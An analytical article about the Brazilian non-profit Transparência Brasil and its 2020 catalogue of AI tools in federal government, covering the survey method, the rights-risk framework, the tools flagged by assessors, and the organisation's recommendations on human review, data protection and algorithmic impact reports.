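# Transparência Brasil and the scrutiny of AI in Brazilian government

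## The organisation and how it came to study algorithms

Transparência Brasil is a non-profit organisation in São Paulo that works for open government and against corruption. Most of its work is on what the state buys, what judges and prosecutors earn, and where members of Congress send the part of the budget they control. In 2020 it began studying how public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI). The project, Transparência Algorítmica ("algorithmic transparency"), produced a catalogue of 44 AI tools, from chatbots to facial recognition, a method for rating their risks to people's rights, and recommendations to government. Algorithmic transparency means public access to information about what a system is for, what data it uses, how it works and how well it performs. The organisation later drew on the project when the Senate debated a law to regulate AI.

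Thirty-three people, including professors, businessmen, journalists, judges and prosecutors, founded Transparência Brasil in March 2000. According to the organisation's *Our History*, they were all dissatisfied with weak official action against corruption. Until 2007 the organisation represented Transparency International, the worldwide anti-corruption network, in Brazil. A separate body, Transparência Internacional Brasil, was among Transparência Brasil's partners in 2025. Eduardo Capobianco, one of the founders, chairs Transparência Brasil's board.

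The work usually starts with public records. According to Transparência Brasil's *About TB*, staff analyse them, take the results to the press and the officials responsible, check whether anyone acts on the recommendations, and go to court only as a last resort. Making the records usable takes considerable effort. For DadosJusBr, a project on pay in the justice system, the team sorted about 3,300 different names for pay items into 60 categories (Transparência Brasil, *Relatório de Impacto 2025*, 2026). Another project, Tá de Pé, follows public building works and money for school meals. During the Covid-19 pandemic it expanded to cover emergency purchases, which Melo (2025), in *Iniciativas que cobram transparência pública*, treats as a typical case of citizens monitoring their government. Where the state has not published a record, staff request it. Achados e Pedidos, launched in 2017, is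 a public repository of such requests, and the Ford Foundation (2022) approved US$200,000 to help journalists and civil society groups use it.

Manoel Galdino was executive director during the AI project, and Juliana Sakai was director of operations. Sakai joined the organisation in 2008. Her biography in *Transparência Brasil*, a profile by the governance research network EGAP, lists a degree in international relations from the University of São Paulo, a master's in political science from Leuphana University in Germany, and periods with the United Nations Development Programme in East Timor and with Transparency International. Galdino was still executive director in February 2022, when the Ford Foundation addressed its grant letter to him. By May 2023 Sakai was signing contracts as executive director, and the 2025 report lists her in that role, with Galdino on the deliberative council. She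 then led a team of 14, and the organisation's annual income was about R$1.2 million.

### The laws and offices involved

Brazil's 1988 constitution contained a right to public information, but it had little practical force until Congress passed the Access to Information Law (Lei de Acesso à Informação, LAI) in 2011. Transparência Brasil says it proposed the draft bill and then, from its seat on a federal advisory council, coordinated the push for a law that would bind every branch and level of government.

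Under the LAI, anyone can ask a public body for information. According to Melo's summary of the procedure, the federal government, the states and all municipalities with more than 10,000 inhabitants must run a portal that accepts requests. If the body refuses, the applicant may appeal twice. The law also sets deadlines for replies and penalties for officials who block information they should release. Practice falls short of the law, and Melo cites earlier research that found the armed forces claiming secrecy without good grounds.

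Public bodies practise passive transparency when they answer requests for information, and active transparency when they routinely publish it on their own initiative. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, regard the two as complements, but the difference matters a great deal for AI because a citizen who does not know that an agency uses an algorithm has no reason to ask about it.

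Personal data come under a different statute, the general data protection law (LGPD), Law 13.709 of 2018. It protects the people whose data go into an AI tool. Officials also cite it to refuse access to records, sometimes because they misread it, and Transparência Brasil monitors such refusals. *Os algoritmos e a transparência* (2025) compares the LGPD with the European Union's data protection regulation and finds relevant differences in how far the duty of transparency reaches, how fully automated decisions are treated, and how the rules are enforced.

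The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) enforces the LGPD. It has also begun to work on AI, and has signed an agreement with its Catalan counterpart, APDCAT, to promote tools for building AI systems that respect fundamental rights. In 2025 Transparência Brasil asked the ANPD to write specific transparency criteria into its rules on sharing data from public databases.

The last of these bodies is the Comptroller General's office (CGU), which is responsible for internal control and transparency within the federal executive. In 2020 it oversaw 319 federal bodies, which made it an obvious but awkward partner for a survey of the federal government.

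### How the project began

The idea came from Tech Camp for Civic Defenders, an intensive introduction to machine learning at Stanford University that Sakai attended while she was director of operations. Mendes (2025) recounts this in *Before the AI hype, TB's project was a pioneer in mapping technologies*, a retrospective for the organisation's own website, where Sakai recalls that debate on algorithmic transparency centred at the time on the big technology companies. Brazilian agencies were also buying and building AI systems without being open about their use, and nobody had surveyed them.

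The money came from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which works on civil society law. ICNL offered seed funding to participants in the course and chose five projects, including Transparência Algorítmica. Consulcamp's *Relatório dos Auditores Independentes sobre as Demonstrações Financeiras*, signed in May 2021, shows R$65,541 from ICNL in 2020, about 7 per cent of Transparência Brasil's donations and project income that year, and nothing in 2019. The report does not state the payment's purpose, so the evidence linking it to the project is Mendes's account and the timing.

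The academic partner was Northwestern University in the United States, where researchers were already doing similar work on American government. They supported the development of a program that searches Brazilian official websites for mentions of AI.

The project's official page, Transparência Brasil's *Transparência Algorítmica*, lists four team members, Sakai, Galdino, Tamara Burg and Jonas Coelho. Burg coordinated the project, did the research with Coelho, and wrote up the results with Sakai and Galdino. The page dates the project from July 2020 to February 2021, but the organisation's timeline puts the launch in 2021. The main publication, *Recomendações de Governança* (Sakai, Galdino and Burg, 2020), is dated February 2020, which must be an error for February 2021 because the text describes a questionnaire sent out in September 2020.

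### Partners at home and abroad

Twelve civil society organisations helped to assess what the tools might do to people's rights. Only some of them specialise in technology:

- the Instituto de Referência em Internet e Sociedade (IRIS) and the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS), which study the internet and digital policy;
- Artigo 19, which defends freedom of expression, and Conectas, a human rights group;
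- the Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor (IDEC), for consumers, and the Instituto de Defesa do Direito de Defesa (IDDD), for people accused of crimes;
- the Instituto Igarapé, which studies public security, the Instituto de Estudos da Religião (ISER), and the Instituto Socioambiental (ISA), which works on the environment and indigenous rights;
- Mulheres Negras Decidem, PretaLab and Minas Programam, which work on the place of women, and black women above all, in politics and technology.

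The breadth was deliberate. Marina Atoji, now the organisation's programme director, told Mendes that technology experts alone would not have been enough, because the state's use of AI most affects groups whose rights are already weakly protected. Sakai and colleagues also thank CodingRights, Data Privacy Brasil and InternetLab, which work on digital rights and data protection, for their support.

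The CGU and the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation helped to write the questionnaire for federal agencies. So did Ceweb.br, a research centre on web technologies. It is part of NIC.br, which runs Brazil's .br internet domain, and is not a government department.

After 2021 the organisation continued its work on AI mostly through networks. Bianca Berti, one of its senior analysts, listed them at a Senate hearing on 2 July 2024, transcribed in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). In Brazil, the organisation belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations, which has been active on the AI bill. For its international networks, Berti named Global Partners Digital, a London company that promotes human rights in digital policy, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI),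 which brings together governments and experts.

The public contract for the London partnership, Global Partners Digital's *Accountable Subgrant Agreement*, provided up to €3,256.59 for staff time between May 2023 and March 2024, from a project funded by the German foreign ministry. In return, Transparência Brasil was to press for a human rights approach to AI in at least two international forums. The options were the Council of Europe's committee drafting a convention on AI, the United Nations talks on a Global Digital Compact, and UNESCO, with lighter monitoring of the UN Human Rights Council. Transparência Brasil also had to contribute to a joint statement and publish a blog post or opinion piece.

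Transparência Brasil's link with GPAI was through Sakai personally, who sat on the advisory group for the report by Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena. The report carries a notice that it reflects the experts' own opinions, not those of their organisations. In 2025 Transparência Brasil also joined UNESCO's global network on the ethics of AI.

Transparência Brasil's funding page, *Transparency*, lists a later grant of US$5,000 from the Cyrilla Collaborative, for February to August 2024, to analyse surveillance technology bought by public security departments. According to Mendes, the research found that these agencies, more often than not, contract for tools to manage data and monitor online activity without clear provisions on personal data, and that they do not apply the LGPD.

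These sums are small compared with the R$380,000 over two years that the same page lists for monitoring budget amendments by members of Congress. The organisation's output roughly matches its funding. For 2025 it counted four reports on public spending and nine on the accountability of the state, mainly the justice system. Under governance and technology it counted one analysis of a regulation and three appearances at meetings and events. AI has remained a sideline for Transparência Brasil, and the organisation's standing on the subject still owes much to the 2020 survey.

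### Independence from the state and from technology companies

The CGU shaped the questions in that survey and oversees the bodies that answered them. It also appears in the resulting catalogue as a user of AI. Accounts differ on who sent out the questionnaire. Sakai and colleagues write that "we" sent it, while the project page and Mendes both credit the CGU. If the CGU did send it, agencies were describing their AI tools to their own overseer. That may have encouraged agencies to reply, since more than 200 of the 319 bodies responded. It may also have made some of them careful about what they admitted, though both effects are conjecture.

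Some features of the project limited the CGU's influence on the conclusions. Sakai and colleagues credit the analysis of harms to representatives of the twelve civil society organisations and mention no role for the CGU in it. Congress, the higher courts and the Federal Court of Auditors received the questions as formal requests under the LAI. The search of government websites did not need any agency's cooperation, so it offered a partial check on what they reported about themselves.

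Transparência Brasil regularly works with the state. Its statutes, reproduced in its 2020 accounts, provide for partnerships with public authorities and for helping them plan and carry out anti-corruption projects. It has sat on a federal council on transparency and corruption since 2003, and later joined federal committees on open data and open government. In 2025 it again partnered with the CGU, on a project about the prices public bodies pay for medicines, and a tool from that project came fourth in a CGU competition.

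As far as the accounts show, these ties are not financial. No Brazilian government body was among the donors in 2020, when the Tinker Foundation and the Ford Foundation supplied most of the income, or among the sources of income for 2025. The ties have not stopped the organisation from opposing the federal government either. In 2025 it lobbied the office of the president's chief of staff against sending Congress a bill to amend the LAI, which it feared would weaken the law. It also alerted the Supreme Court that a federal platform had been withholding documents on the use of budget amendments, and more than 16 million of them became accessible again. This is reasonable evidence of independence from the executive in general, but it does not directly test how freely the organisation would criticise an AI tool belonging to the CGU.

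A second question about the accounts concerns money from technology companies. In 2019 Google gave R$243,430 and Facebook R$81,787, together almost a third of that year's donations and project income. By 2020, the year the survey began, Google's contribution had stopped and Facebook's had fallen to R$19,033. Neither company was a source of income in 2025. The survey covered government tools, not the companies' own products, but the organisation has since complained, through Mendes, of intense lobbying by big technology firms over the AI bill.

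## What the 2020 survey found in public bodies

Most of the 44 tools in Transparência Brasil's catalogue served officials rather than the public, and almost two thirds were decision-support tools, which either made decisions themselves or informed human ones. The survey is a useful record of what agencies disclosed in 2020, but it is much weaker evidence of harm because nobody tested the tools.

The results came out in February 2021, the date given by Sakai, Galdino and Burg (2021), in *Governance Recommendations*, the English edition.

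### How the search worked

The September 2020 questionnaire went to all 319 federal executive bodies listed in e-SIC, the government's online system for information requests. Transparência Brasil reports 200 or more replies on its project page, a response rate of about 63 per cent or more. The published results list only bodies that had an AI tool, so readers cannot tell which of the others had no AI and which did not reply.

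The formal requests under the LAI went to seven bodies outside the executive:

- the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies;
- the Federal Court of Auditors (Tribunal de Contas da União, TCU);
- the National Justice Council, which oversees the administration of the courts;
- the Supreme Court, the Superior Court of Justice and the Superior Labour Court.

The organisation posted these requests and the replies on Achados e Pedidos, where anyone can check them.

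For the website search, the team ran Google queries for terms related to AI, machine learning and predictive models, and kept only results from official Brazilian domains. Staff then reviewed 6,195 of these addresses and marked each as relevant or not. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate from the words on a page how likely it was to concern government use of AI. They did this partly so that civil society groups could find new cases later, and the code is public.

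All the training examples came from keyword searches, so the model learned to sort pages that already mentioned AI in familiar terms. It could not learn to recognise tools that agencies describe in other words or never mention online. Sakai and colleagues promise further tests for bias but report neither an accuracy figure nor how many of the 44 tools each method found.

### What the 44 tools were for

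The team sorted the tools by whether they had a role in decisions and by whether their users were officials or the public.

| Main users | Decision-support tools | Tools without a decision role | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Officials | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| The public | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 28 | 16 | 44 |

The civil society organisations worried most about the 20 tools that support officials' decisions, since these help public servants take actions that affect people who may never know a tool was involved. The 16 tools with no role in decisions seemed less risky. One of them, which the health regulator Anvisa was still developing, would group similar comments sent to public consultations. The assessors still saw a possible problem with it, because poor grouping could hide objections to pesticides or genetically modified food.

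The cell is empty partly because of how the categories are defined. Sakai and colleagues treat chatbots as decision-support tools that deal directly with the public, but Banco do Brasil's chatbot, for example, answered common questions about the bank's products, which doesn't clearly inform any decision. A stricter reading of the definitions would move some chatbots into the empty cell and lower the total of 28.

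The catalogue at the end of the publication does not show which cell each tool belongs to, so readers cannot rebuild the table. It also has 43 entries, not 44, with no explanation for the difference. Four institutions account for 20 of them: TCU has seven, the agricultural research company Embrapa five, and Banco do Brasil and the Federal Police four each. The other tools include one that detects collusion between bidders for public contracts and one that forecasts traffic on federal roads. At least two of Embrapa's tools, one for counting fruit and one for spotting disease in wheat leaves, were still in development.

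### The figures on bias and effectiveness

Two further results became public in July 2024, when Bianca Berti presented the survey to the Senate committee on AI. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Berti said that nobody had considered possible biases during the development and use of 56 per cent of the tools. Berti also said that 47 per cent had no measure of effectiveness, so they might do no better than a roll of a die.

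Neither percentage appears in the 2021 publication, and Berti did not say how many tools they were based on. If they were rounded normally, the total was not 44, because no whole numbers of tools out of 44 give both percentages. The total could have been 43, the number of catalogue entries, since 24 tools would make 56 per cent and 20 would make 47. But 36, the number of tools for officials, also fits, as do several other totals.

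The percentages also depend on what agencies wrote in their replies. An agency may have tested a tool without reporting it, or claimed to have considered bias after a superficial check. The percentages are therefore better evidence of poor documentation than of how many tools were biased or useless.

### What the assessors said of particular systems

The catalogue briefly describes each tool and comments on how it might affect rights. For all six systems below, the assessors inferred the harm from the tool's design and purpose. They had no error rates by race or income, no record of wrong decisions and no complaints from people affected.

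The Federal Police used PalasNET to record information from the confidential phase of investigations. It combined image and facial recognition with criminal profiling, and the police said they had trained it on a criminal database. The assessors feared false matches for black people, the poor and residents of the urban outskirts. Sakai and colleagues call this highly likely, given discrimination in Brazilian criminal justice. That is a reasonable basis for demanding a test, but the size of any effect would depend on the database and on how investigators used the matches, neither of which was public.

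AI Desk, also a Federal Police tool, helped to identify faces, sorted them into age groups, recognised objects and estimated whether an image contained nudity. According to the catalogue, it was trained on the national collection of child sexual abuse images, and its description does not mention street cameras, which suggests that it was for examining images the police already held. This makes it a poor example of facial recognition in public places, which the publication uses it to illustrate. The organisation says that such surveillance always undermines the presumption of innocence because it watches everyone without prior suspicion. The catalogue's other concern, that facial recognition tends to be less accurate for black people, would still apply to AI Desk.

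The Localizador de Evidências Digitais ("digital evidence finder") processed text for the same force. It picked out names, companies, addresses, sums of money and telephone numbers, and estimated risks, including fraud. Such systems tend to work better on standard written Portuguese, so the assessors feared it would make errors about people who had little schooling or wrote in slang. They had seen no evidence of precautions, so they concluded that the tool breached the principles of transparency and non-discrimination. The lack of evidence supports the complaint about transparency, but it does not show that the tool discriminated.

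At the university hospital of Maranhão, a chatbot questioned patients with Covid-19 symptoms and classified their risk of infection. The assessors warned that it might miss an unusual combination of symptoms or fail people who wrote poorly, and that its criteria might favour white and wealthier patients. The publication is inconsistent about whether patients could get an immediate explanation of the result, which matters to a patient who disagrees with it. The main text says they could not, but the catalogue says they could.

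Bem-te-vi, a tool at the Superior Labour Court, classified cases and predicted how they would move through the judges' offices. TCU's *Relatório de Levantamento*, which reports on a 2021 audit survey, adds that the tool sent cases to analysts based on a predictive model. The fear was that it could weaken access to justice and the duty to give reasons for a ruling if it came to automate choices that belong to judges. Even a tool that worked well might hold back the development of case law by steering judges towards past decisions.

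The Supreme Court's Victor tool read appeals and matched them to themes of "general repercussion", the legal test of whether a constitutional question matters beyond the parties to the case. Sakai and colleagues placed it among the tools without a decision role because, in their view, it only speeds up the work. But according to the catalogue, a lawyer who knew how Victor worked could fill an appeal with the right keywords and improve its chances of being heard, which would mean that Victor does influence a decision.

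Bem-te-vi also sorts cases, and the team counted it as a decision-support tool. Moving Victor to that category would raise the category's share only from 64 to 66 per cent, but it would take a Supreme Court system out of the group that the publication calls lower risk. Data on how often staff change Victor's output would settle the matter. The assessors similarly asked how often judges followed the suggestions of the Superior Court of Justice's system, which recommended how to rule on an appeal. The publication doesn't include such figures for any of the courts.

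The catalogue oddly has no comment on how a fraud detection tool at the social security agency, INSS, might affect rights. The tool looked for unusual patterns in the granting of benefits, and its entry on rights reads only "Sem considerações" ("no comments"). The only other tool without a comment detected when partner stations rebroadcast images from the public channel TV Brasil. The assessors did comment on a tool involving wheat leaves, and they wrote that the fraud detector at Caixa, a state bank, could have a profound effect on people's lives. INSS said its tool only identified signs of irregularity, but a false alarm could still bring a pensioner under suspicion, so the missing comment should not be read as a finding that the tool was safe.

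The CGU helped to write the questionnaire, but the assessors still criticised its fraud-detection tool. They warned that the tool might favour or harm local administrators because of their politics, or produce false alarms that diverted investigators.

The record of what happened to these systems later is patchy. TCU's auditors gave Bem-te-vi as an example of an implemented system. Mendes, writing in December 2025, describes Bem-te-vi and the Superior Court of Justice's tool as they were in 2020 and does not say whether the courts still use them. Mendes's retrospective mentions no later study in which the organisation examined a single system. The 2024 research on surveillance technology covered the contracts of public security agencies in general. Marina Atoji, quoted there, judges that little has changed since 2020 and that citizens still learn little about whether technology screens their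 access to public services.

### Gaps in the catalogue

The survey relied heavily on what agencies chose to report. The official filling in the form had to know about a system, recognise it as AI and be willing to describe it. Sakai and colleagues used the broad definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. The Maranhão chatbot fits this definition even though it followed a predefined sequence of commands, but another agency might have thought such a program too simple to report.

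TCU's survey gives a rough check on what the catalogue missed. Its auditors cited AI systems at nine institutions as examples, and four entries in their list appear to match the 2020 catalogue. The others belong to the electricity regulator, the metrology institute, the Treasury, the Chamber of Deputies and two regional courts. Transparência Brasil had not sent requests to regional courts, but it had asked the Chamber, whose Ulisses platform is a collection of AI algorithms for legislative work. Some of these systems may have been introduced after September 2020, so not all of them are proven omissions, but they show that the catalogue was soon incomplete.

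The catalogue contains nothing from the intelligence agency or the three armed services, apart from a Covid-19 screening tool at the armed forces' hospital. These institutions may have had no AI, may not have replied, or may have kept their AI secret, which makes secrecy hard to measure. The police who did reply gave descriptions of only a sentence or two.

The largest gap is in coverage of state and municipal government. Berti told the Senate that the survey covered government "mainly" at federal level, but every entry in the catalogue is federal. The website search could have picked up state and municipal pages, but none produced an entry. This matters most for policing, because state forces do most of it in Brazil. Mendes writes that the survey indicated widespread use of AI in public security, yet the catalogue has only four police tools, all from one federal force. An undergraduate thesis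 by Costa (2023) later found 13 federal initiatives in public security. Costa identified possible harms to rights in all of them and concluded that public managers were not doing everything needed to reduce the risks.

### Later surveys and the official count

TCU's auditors sent their own questionnaire to 293 federal organisations in all three branches of government, and 263 replied, or 90 per cent. An audit court has more power to obtain answers than a non-profit, which probably helps to explain the higher response rate. Of those that replied, 100 neither used AI nor planned to, and 88 were only planning to use it. The remaining 75, or 28.5 per cent, had at least begun experimenting with it. That share includes organisations that had only pilot projects, so the proportion with AI in regular use was lower.

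The two surveys had different aims. TCU wanted to know how far organisations had come with AI and what held them back. It found that the main obstacle was a shortage of staff who understood the technology. Among organisations past the planning stage that built AI themselves, 39 had five or fewer such staff. The auditors limited their work to machine learning and made the detailed questions about individual systems optional. Even so, they counted 59 systems that used traditional supervised methods alone, more than Transparência Brasil had in its whole catalogue. Like Transparência Brasil, they found that most AI served internal work rather than the public directly.

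TCU describes Transparência Brasil's survey as the first its auditors identified. Mendes turns this into the slightly larger claim that it was the first of its kind. The auditors also cite a 2021 study of AI in the courts by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institution. The study covered regional and state courts, which Transparência Brasil's information requests had not reached.

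*Inteligência Artificial no Poder Executivo Federal* (Santos, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent official count, taken from a compulsory annual self-assessment run by the federal digital government secretariat, where the authors work. In November 2025, 234 federal executive bodies reported 182 AI systems in operation, up from 117 a year earlier, as well as 144 pilots and 341 projects under consideration. Fifty-eight bodies had at least one system in operation, up from 41 in 2024.

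Comparing 182 with 44 exaggerates the growth. Ten of the catalogue's 43 entries belong to the courts and TCU, which the official count leaves out, and at least three of the remaining 33 were still in development. That leaves at most 30 comparable tools, and the survey missed some. Growth since 2020 has clearly been large, but these figures don't give a reliable rate.

The newer surveys also differ from one another. Santos and colleagues also report an independent survey from 2023 in which 49 per cent of federal bodies, 28 per cent of state bodies and 68 per cent of judicial bodies said they used AI. Two years later, the official self-assessment found systems in operation at only a quarter of the executive bodies that answered. This is probably because the surveys covered different bodies and asked different questions. An office whose staff use a commercial chatbot, for example, can say it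 uses AI without having deployed its own system. *Inteligência Artificial na Administração Pública Brasileira* (2025) proposes a standard model for documenting AI in public administration, which would make such counts easier to compare.

Such totals do not replace a catalogue of what each tool does and whom it might affect. Berti told senators in 2024 that repeating the 2020 survey would require sending out requests and questionnaires again, because public bodies still did not organise the information clearly or publish it on their transparency portals.

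## How the organisation rates risk and what it asks of government

Transparência Brasil wrote a list of questions for judging whether a public body's AI tool threatens people's rights, and made four recommendations for governing such tools. *Estrutura de Avaliação de Riscos* ("risk assessment framework"; Sakai, Galdino and Burg, 2020) sets out the questions for civil society groups from different fields to answer together. The questions are good, but the framework has no rule for turning answers into ratings, and the 2020 catalogue rarely contains enough information to answer them.

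### The assessment framework

Assessors first record the public body responsible for a tool, the tool's name, the type of application, the statistical model, the input data, the output and the degree of decision support. The degree of support depends on whether the tool only makes a diagnosis, also suggests an action, or also takes the decision itself.

They then answer 33 questions about risk, grouped under four headings, and rate the impact under each as high, moderate or low. They answer eight more questions to rate transparency on the same scale.

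| Rating | Questions | One of the questions, paraphrased |
|---|---:|---|
| Nature of the tool | 12 | Is there evidence that the algorithm works in the setting where the agency uses it? |
| Discrimination | 7 | Did anyone test whether error rates are equal or lower for minority groups? |
| Privacy | 12 | Can people choose not to have an algorithm analyse their data? |
| Abuse against civic space | 2 | Could anyone use the information to monitor activists or political, ethnic or religious groups? |
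| Transparency | 8 | Can someone explain a result to the person it affects? |

The nature of the tool means what it is for and what happens if it goes wrong. When a program that sorts official letters makes a mistake, an employee forwards the letter and the office loses some time, but a mistake by a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend may lead to someone losing their liberty. Assessors also ask whether the tool could harm rights by design, even when it makes no errors.

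Discrimination can come from data that leave out some groups or measure the wrong thing. Sakai and colleagues give the example of an American hospital algorithm that used health plan payments to estimate how ill patients were. It wrongly rated black patients as healthier than white ones, because white patients had better access to health plans.

The framework has no rule for turning answers into a rating or for handling blanks. Counting the yeses would not work, because a yes is reassuring when the question is about an ethics committee but worrying when it is about the need for sensitive data. One group of assessors might rate a tool as high risk because the agency reported no test for bias, while another might rate it as moderate because it had no evidence of harm. Such differences would make it hard to compare agencies, and an agency that disputed its rating would have no rule to cite.

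One argument for relying on judgement is that, with a simple formula, eleven good answers about procedure could outweigh one grave threat to liberty. Assessors could keep their discretion and still be more consistent if they published their reasons and never gave a low rating when key answers were missing. The catalogue includes comments on rights but no high, moderate or low ratings, so readers cannot check how consistently the method works in practice.

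### A worked example: predicting who will drop out

The Federal University of Santa Maria used a tool to predict which students would drop out of their courses, and said it had trained the tool on academic data. Sakai and colleagues call the tool Weka, which is also the name of a general machine learning package, so the university may have given the name of the software it used rather than the name of its own system.

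The risk depends on what the university does with a prediction. Suppose it denies financial aid to students whom the tool flags as likely to leave. Some who would have stayed with aid then leave because they cannot afford to continue. Their departures make the predictions look correct, and if staff retrain the tool on those records, it will flag similar students with more confidence.

Suppose that, of 100 flagged students, 40 would leave if they received aid and 60 would leave if they did not. Denying them aid raises the tool's success rate from 40 to 60 per cent, so the tool looks more accurate because its use led 20 more students to leave. If the university gave these students extra help instead, more of them would stay, and the tool would look less accurate even though it had been useful.

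Sakai and colleagues offer no evidence that the university denied anyone aid. In the main text they warn that treating financial hardship or motherhood as a risk factor could harm women, black people and the poor, but in the catalogue they write that the model should include socio-economic factors, because students with good marks may still leave for lack of money. Both points can be right, because a university needs to know about hardship in order to offer help, but would be punishing students for being poor if it used the scores to withhold aid.

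The organisation published no ratings for this tool. The available information would support roughly these:

| Rating | What the information supports | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the tool | High if a flag can cost a student aid, much lower if it only leads to help | What staff do with a flag, and whether a person reviews each case |
| Discrimination | No firm rating | Error rates by sex, race and income |
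| Privacy | At least moderate, since the tool uses student records | Whether students know about it or can opt out |
| Abuse against civic space | Probably low | The full list of data |
| Transparency | Low | Accuracy, any impact report, and who can explain a result |

The catalogue's annex describes the tool as a way to improve the ombudsman's service and the handling of LAI requests. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the wording is identical to the description of a tool at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, and the comments underneath are about dropping out.

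### Representative data

The four recommendations cover training data, human review, data protection, and transparency with explainability, the ability to tell an affected person how and why a system produced a result.

Agencies should check that training data represent every group the tool will affect and do not carry over past discrimination. Developers' prejudices can also bias the system when they clean the data or test the model. To address this, Sakai and colleagues adopt InternetLab's main remedy, a more diverse team. They want contracts for AI systems to require representative data and a prior impact report, and they want outside auditors to have access to the training data.

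Agencies could enforce contract terms, but representative data would not solve every problem. Even if the dropout model's data covered every student at the university, the model could still help cause the departures it predicted.

### Human review and article 20 of the LGPD

Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions that profile their personality, work, consumption or credit. The organisation that controls the data must also give clear information about the criteria and procedures used, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy.

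The difficulty is the word "solely" (*unicamente*). Most of the decision-support tools in the survey advised officials, and Sakai and colleagues could not tell how much the officials contributed to any given decision. On a narrow reading, an official who approves a recommendation after only a glance makes it a human decision, and the person affected loses the right to a review. Sakai and colleagues argue that almost nobody could use the right under this reading.

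Even people who qualify have no guarantee that a human will review their case. The article's third paragraph would have required a natural person to do it, but a veto removed it. The article still grants a right to "review", which an agency could arguably satisfy by running the case through another program.

Transparência Brasil therefore asked the ANPD to read "solely" broadly, and called for regulation or a new law to guarantee a human reviewer. It based this reading on the LGPD's principles and on the fact that the state processes the data. It also cited the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to human intervention, and the Santa Clara Principles, which deal with content moderation.

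The European comparison only partly supports this argument. The GDPR provides for human intervention, but by the organisation's own account it applies, like article 20, to decisions based solely on automation, so it leaves the same problem of interpretation. The practical argument is stronger, because the right gives little protection if someone can remove it by clicking a button. Yet three entries in the catalogue, including the one for the dropout tool, assume that article 20 already guarantees human review.

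*Artificial intelligence in public management* (Cavalcante, 2026) describes a TCU audit of the automated first assessment of benefit claims at INSS, the social security agency. Automation significantly increased the rate of refusals, and claimants did not receive adequate explanations. INSS had also failed to replace the staff needed to analyse claims, and processing sometimes took four times as long as the law allows. These findings are firmer evidence of a problem than the catalogue's predictions, although a higher refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong.

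### Protection of personal data

The organisation mostly asks government to follow existing law on personal data. Under the LGPD, public bodies must explain the legal basis, purpose and procedures of their data processing, preferably on their websites. They must also be able to show that their safeguards work. Sakai and colleagues add that agencies should collect only the data a service needs, and that the ANPD should check whether an AI tool uses the data for the purpose people were told about.

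The framework uses San Diego as an example of how a technology's purpose can change. The city installed thousands of cameras on street lights to study traffic. The data was of little use for improving traffic, but the police used the footage without oversight.

### Transparency, trade secrets and impact reports

Sakai and colleagues would prefer agencies to use open code. They say agencies should publish it with a description of how the algorithm works and what training data it uses, along with the data themselves or an anonymised version if possible. Agencies should also practise active transparency, and anyone should be able to request a list of the systems in use.

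When trade secrecy or another restriction blocks disclosure, the organisation proposes two options for debate. The simpler one is for the agency to publish at least the input and output variables and the type of algorithm, such as a regression or a neural network. The variables that influenced a decision should also be public, and the steps that led to it should be traceable. The other option is regular audits by outside experts, who would check whether the tool achieves its purpose and whether it harms fundamental rights.

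The public could learn more from an audit than from a list of variables, which does not show how often a tool is wrong. But the auditors would need access to the confidential material, and the publication does not explain who would appoint or pay them.

Sakai and colleagues also argue that explainability takes more than answering individual complaints. They want public prosecutors and the ANPD to supervise AI systems as well, because ordinary citizens cannot always check the results, even with plenty of information.

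The organisation also demands an algorithmic impact report, a published assessment of a system's likely effects on rights, before an agency starts using the system. Under the framework, the report should give the system's purpose, the people and rights it may affect, the tests for bias and the steps taken to reduce harm. Later reports would update the tests and describe what had happened to the people affected.

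The framework would require a report for every AI system developed for public purposes, but the recommendations would require one only for systems that affect rights, may harm citizens "and" involve sensitive data, especially genetic data. If all three conditions must apply, the dropout tool might not need a report, because academic records are not necessarily sensitive data under the LGPD. Requiring a report whenever a tool may affect rights would close this gap without covering programs that only sort letters.

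### The 2021 position on public security

The organisation was strictest about AI in public security, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty or their lives. It said the authorities should bar such uses until a specific law regulates them. The LGPD excludes public security but provides for a separate law on the subject, and Sakai and colleagues argue that the LGPD's principles apply in the meantime.

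The organisation demanded a moratorium worded to cover all AI for public security, not just facial recognition. Taken literally, it would also have stopped the police from using AI to sort images of child sexual abuse, a consequence the publication does not discuss. The reasoning on facial recognition, however, points towards a permanent ban. If surveillance of everyone in a public place always undermines the presumption of innocence, as the organisation holds, regulating it by law would not remove the objection. A narrower moratorium on surveillance in public places would have fitted the argument better.

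### Cost, security and the limits of open code

All this documentation takes time and money. In the United Kingdom, agencies need weeks and possibly months to complete an entry for the national register of algorithmic tools, according to case studies from the GPAI project on which Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena worked. In Brazil, 187 of the 234 federal bodies in the 2025 self-assessment told the government that lack of funds was already an obstacle to developing AI, Santos and colleagues report.

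Publication can also save money, because agencies can see which tools others already have and avoid buying the same ones again. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena add that publishing frequently requested information would reduce the number of individual requests. These savings are plausible, but neither study measures them. The more convincing reply is to demand the most detail for tools that can lead to someone losing a benefit or their liberty, and much less for other tools.

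Security is a more serious objection to publishing code. In 2019, a citizen of El Salvador asked for the source code of health ministry systems. The country's information authority ordered that 49 systems stay confidential for seven years because disclosure could make them vulnerable. But in 2017, the equivalent authority in Catalonia ordered the release of a program that chose the members of university entrance exam boards, reasoning that people had an interest in checking that it treated everyone equally.

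Transparência Brasil's alternatives to open code address part of this objection, since an agency can describe a system without exposing its code to hackers. They work less well for fraud detection, where even a list of the most important variables could help someone avoid being caught. Confidential audits with published conclusions would suit such tools better.

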